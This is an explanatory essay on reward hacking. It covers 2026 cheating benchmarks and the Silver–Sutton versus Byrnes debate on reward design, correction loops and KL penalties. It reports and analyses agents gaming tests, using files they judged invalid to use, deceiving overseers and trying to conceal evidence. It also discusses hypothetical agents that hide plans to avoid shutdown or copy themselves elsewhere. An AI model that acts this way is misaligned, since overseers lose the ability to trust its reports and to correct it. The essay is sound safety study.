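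Agents often cheat even when they can tell they shouldn't. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, and the agents often submitted results they recognised as invalid. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In a separate test, CheatBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus failed seven times to design a protein and then found another agent's finished calculations. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, Opus wrote that it should not look at or copy them, then opened the file a second later.

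The measured rates vary too widely for a single figure to describe current models. The table gives the lowest and highest rates in four sets of results from 2026. The Center for AI Safety runs CheatBench, and the last row comes from a tracker by the security company Gray Swan.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, hacking exercises | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | GPT-5.4, 14.1% |
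| CheatBench, earlier results | GPT-6 Astra, 48.2% | Grok 4.6, 81.5% |
| CheatBench, later results | Claude Opus 5.5, 11% | Grok, 78% |
| Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports the later CheatBench results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan's. The tests define cheating differently. CheatBench leaves a file with the answer in the agent's workspace and, as 24tv.ua notes, does not expressly forbid using it. Some people would call using it resourceful. The institute counted attempts to get round the rules of each exercise. A model's behaviour can also depend on the kind of task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of CheatBench's game tasks and in all of its tasks on reports and factual knowledge.

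The low rates for some models show that developers can greatly reduce reward hacking, at least on tests like these, but not that the tendency has gone. *BAITBENCH* and Gray Swan both use a fixed set of scenarios, and a developer who removes the known exploits may leave others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) addresses part of this problem by building detectable exploits into realistic programming tasks, so that a program can identify a hack without a human or AI judge. It then tests whether a warning in the prompt about some exploits also prevents others.

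Reward hacking in training could also affect behaviour elsewhere. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, studies this concern. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow fault to unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide such behaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts. If so, passing an ordinary test after a remedy is weak evidence that the remedy worked.

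### A reward that adapts to the user

Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to compute a reward that adapts to each user. The network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, then select and combine measurable signals that fit the user's goal. These might be heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps for someone who wants to get fitter, or exam results for someone learning Spanish.

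The user would also report how satisfied they were, and training would use these reports to adjust the network. The agent learns to maximise the current combination of signals, while the network learns which combination leads to satisfied users. Suppose a fitness agent is rewarded only for steps and recommends so much walking that its user is exhausted. The user complains, and the network gives more weight to sleep. A few complaints could guide an agent that learns from millions of measurements.

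The proposal deals with two problems raised earlier in the debate. The user does not have to choose the weights in advance, and the agent can discover methods that an expert would have rejected before seeing the results. But Silver and Sutton only sketch the proposal, without specifying how to train the network or reporting any experiments with it.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but he objects that every reward signal in their proposal is a proxy. An agent rewarded for the steps counted by a user's wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint-shaking machine or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam.

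Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward does not solve the problem, because the reward would still depend on a measurement. A sufficiently capable agent could pressure the user into giving good ratings, or change the user so that they showed fewer signs of distress. Byrnes challenges anyone with a better idea to write down the reward function, and says he will explain how an agent could game it.

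Byrnes then considers the two levels of learning. Suppose the network can choose among rewards with 100 adjustable weights. If every possible setting leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a clever method of choosing between the settings does not help. The argument depends on every setting being dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples but does not prove. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not prove it either, since it shows only that harmful changes exist, not that the best policy for each proxy is catastrophic.

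Goal misgeneralisation is a separate problem that can arise even if the reward is perfect. For instance, an agent that judges it useful to copy itself to another computer may do so before it receives any negative reward.

Designers could make the agent care only about the next hour, which would remove most of its reasons to acquire power. Researchers at DeepMind have studied a related method, MONA, that discourages long plans people cannot understand. Byrnes thinks such limits would also remove the long-term planning that makes the proposed agents useful. Silver and Sutton want agents that find strategies beyond human understanding, but Byrnes thinks this ability is what makes the agents dangerous.

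One commenter found some of Byrnes's examples unrealistic, because an agent could not force anyone to give it good ratings early in training and would learn other values first. Byrnes replied that a learner good enough to run a company must be able to give up early habits when it finds something better. A chess program first learns that losing its queen is bad but later learns to sacrifice it. People have likewise found ways to trigger their innate rewards, such as ice cream and video games, that did not exist when those rewards evolved.

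### Correcting faults as they appear

The strongest reply is that designers do not need a perfect reward if they can correct it in time. Silver and Sutton argue that in the familiar example of a machine that turns all of the Earth's resources into paperclips, the reward could change as soon as people showed concern, long before the resources ran out. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them. They accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

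Experience partly supports this. For example, the makers of Sony's racing agent added a reward for overtaking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalizes the idea. Under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. The user-guided reward would need both a similar guarantee and feedback that stays accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

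Byrnes calls this cycle of training, watching and repairing "the usual agent debugging loop". He expects it to keep working for some time and to make a lot of money, but he argues that it stops working when an agent plans well enough to foresee the repair. An agent whose plans would fail if its programmers edited it has a reason to hide those plans and make itself hard to switch off, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed has a reason to pack a lunch.

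Early warnings might not help, because engineers would use the same loop to remove them. They would penalise an agent's failed attempt to deceive its users, and the next version might deceive them more successfully. METR raises a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, so METR would be more concerned if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

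The disagreement is thus about whether a solution will come before an agent can do irreversible harm. Another commenter described Silver's side as expecting that engineers will be able to work through the problem in time. Byrnes responds that nobody yet knows whether the problem has a solution. The disagreement can't be settled from today's incidents. Engineers still detect and repair many faults, but behaviour like the attempts at concealment would make repair harder.

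### Whether reward hacking would hold capability back

Reward hacking could also keep an agent from becoming capable enough to be dangerous. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that AlphaZero learned from games in which it could hardly cheat. An agent trained to do research, however, might learn to write papers that look good to graders but contain no real results. If every attempt to automate research ended this way, progress would stall until somebody found a general solution to reward hacking, which would also benefit safety.

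Byrnes thinks a simple method would avoid the stall. The owner has a button that delivers reward and presses it only once the agent has clearly succeeded. An agent told to earn a billion dollars would get nothing for a convincing business plan and would be rewarded only when the money was in the bank. This would motivate the agent until it became capable of seizing the button. The method would not work for AI safety research, because experts often cannot agree on whether an argument is sound.

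The commenter objected that relying on people to judge the work gives up much of the value of automating it. That is less of a problem if a person only has to check a bank balance. A larger difficulty is that the reward would be extremely sparse, because building a company can take years and each attempt would produce only one success or failure. Byrnes assumes that future agents can learn from such rewards, since he considers this necessary for general intelligence. If they cannot, designers will have to reward intermediate results, and reward hacking will limit capability, as the commenter suggests.

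### Staying close to human behaviour

Designers can also limit reward hacking by penalising the agent for drifting from a human policy. Amin and colleagues' formula for the best balance between reward and penalty shows how much this helps.

Suppose a kitchen robot could cover the camera, which people do once in a million times. With a penalty weight of β = 0.3 and an advantage of 1 over ordinary actions, the robot would do it about once in 36,000 times. With an advantage of 5, it would do it about 95% of the time. At this weight, the penalty keeps the exploit rare when its advantage is small but not when it is large. A stronger penalty, with β = 1, would reduce the 95% rate to about one in 7,000.

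But the formula does not distinguish an exploit from an invention. If the robot discovered an excellent way of cleaning with the same advantage and the same rarity among people, the stronger penalty would suppress that too, as it would moves like AlphaGo's unusual one in its second game against Lee Sedol. Protecting against a flawed reward therefore conflicts with improving on human performance, unless the designers have some other way to check what the agent has found.

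In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and colleagues identified a further weakness. Designers have only a model that predicts what people would do, not the human policy itself. A cautious predictor cannot rule much out in a situation unlike anything in its data, so it gives some probability to strange behaviour.

For example, suppose the predictor gives a one in 1,000 chance that, after an unfamiliar kind of power cut, a person would spend the whole day pressing a sensor. After several presses, the predictor confidently expects more, so each further press adds almost nothing to the penalty. The total penalty is about β × log 1,000, or 6.9β, however long the pressing lasts. If each press gives a reward of 1, a robot that presses 10,000 times collects far more reward than it loses to the penalty, which is only about 690 even with β = 100. A clever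 agent might also bring about an unfamiliar situation on purpose to keep the penalty small.

Cohen and colleagues supported this with a mathematical argument and an experiment in which they trained a language model on reward. They acknowledged that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. As a remedy, they proposed making the agent avoid anything a person might not do, according to any plausible model of that person, and ask for help when the models' predictions differ. This is safer in unfamiliar situations, but an agent that stopped whenever it met something new would be of little use as a general learner.

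### Whether pretrained models inherit human norms

Language models may have some protection that Silver and Sutton's agents would lack. Human text contains many examples of people being honest and considerate, and pretraining makes a model likely to continue in the same way. Byrnes accepts this as evidence in favour of today's models, and thinks that if one seems kind, its kindness probably comes from the human behaviour it learned to reproduce. An agent trained almost entirely on reward lacks this source of kindness, and he expects it to cooperate only when cooperation benefits it.

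The evidence on cheating partly supports him. R1-Zero used exploits far more often than DeepSeek-V3, as one would expect if reward training weakened inherited norms. But the models in Çağatan's tests gamed their tasks without any reward training on those tasks. Human text also contains plenty of cheating, and a base model has learned to continue both honest and dishonest behaviour. The agents that used a shortcut they had recognised as invalid evidently knew the norm but did not follow it.

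A commenter on *we need a field of reward function design* suggests reconciling these findings by viewing pretraining as supplying many possible ways to behave and later training as selecting among them. This fits the wide differences between models all trained on large amounts of human text. It also means that norms inherited from pretraining are a useful starting point for designers but are not guaranteed to survive heavy reward training. A clear test would be to train several copies of one base model for different lengths of time on rewards with known loopholes, then measure how honestly they behave on unrelated tasks.

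### The call for a field of reward design

*We need a field of reward function design*, also by Byrnes, argues that researchers have neglected the choice of reward. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may contain a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. Byrnes sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where AI-minded researchers study how the brain learns from reward but rarely the reward itself, which he locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

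A designer might want to give an agent a negative reward for every lie, but a program can do so only when it detects the lie. In practice the agent receives a negative reward for getting caught, and one way to avoid that is to lie more skilfully.

People have rewards too, yet many people are honest when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks this comes partly from social drives that respond to a person's thoughts as well as to events. A mathematician might refuse a pill that gave her a false memory of solving a famous problem, and many people would take no pleasure in admiration they knew they had not earned. Engineers might similarly compute part of an artificial agent's reward from its internal plans, but they would need to read those plans reliably. Another commenter warned that an agent might learn to think in forms the reward did not detect.

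Byrnes has proposed hypotheses about how these drives work in the brain but says he has no reward function he would trust. He is optimistic mainly because some people are both very capable and kind, so a suitable combination of reward and upbringing seems possible. The proposal would also apply to language models. One commenter on the same essay noted that most research examines the few rewards developers already use, and that hardly anyone compares the behaviour different rewards produce.

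Other commenters questioned Byrnes's comparison between a person's short period of driving practice and the 15 years and billions of dollars that companies have spent on self-driving cars. They replied that a learner driver already has more than a dozen years of experience of the world, much of it in or near cars. Engineers have also spent over a century adapting vehicles, roads and signs to human abilities, and tens of millions of people have died in the process. A blind person could not learn to drive on these roads, however good the reward in their brain. The commenters concluded that earlier learning and a suitable environment explain much of the difference in speed.

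This is a good objection to using human learning speed as evidence for a special reward. It does not affect the argument about honesty and kindness, which concerns what an agent comes to want, not how quickly it learns. But it suggests that a machine with a copy of the human reward function would still need something like a childhood before it could learn to drive in 30 hours.
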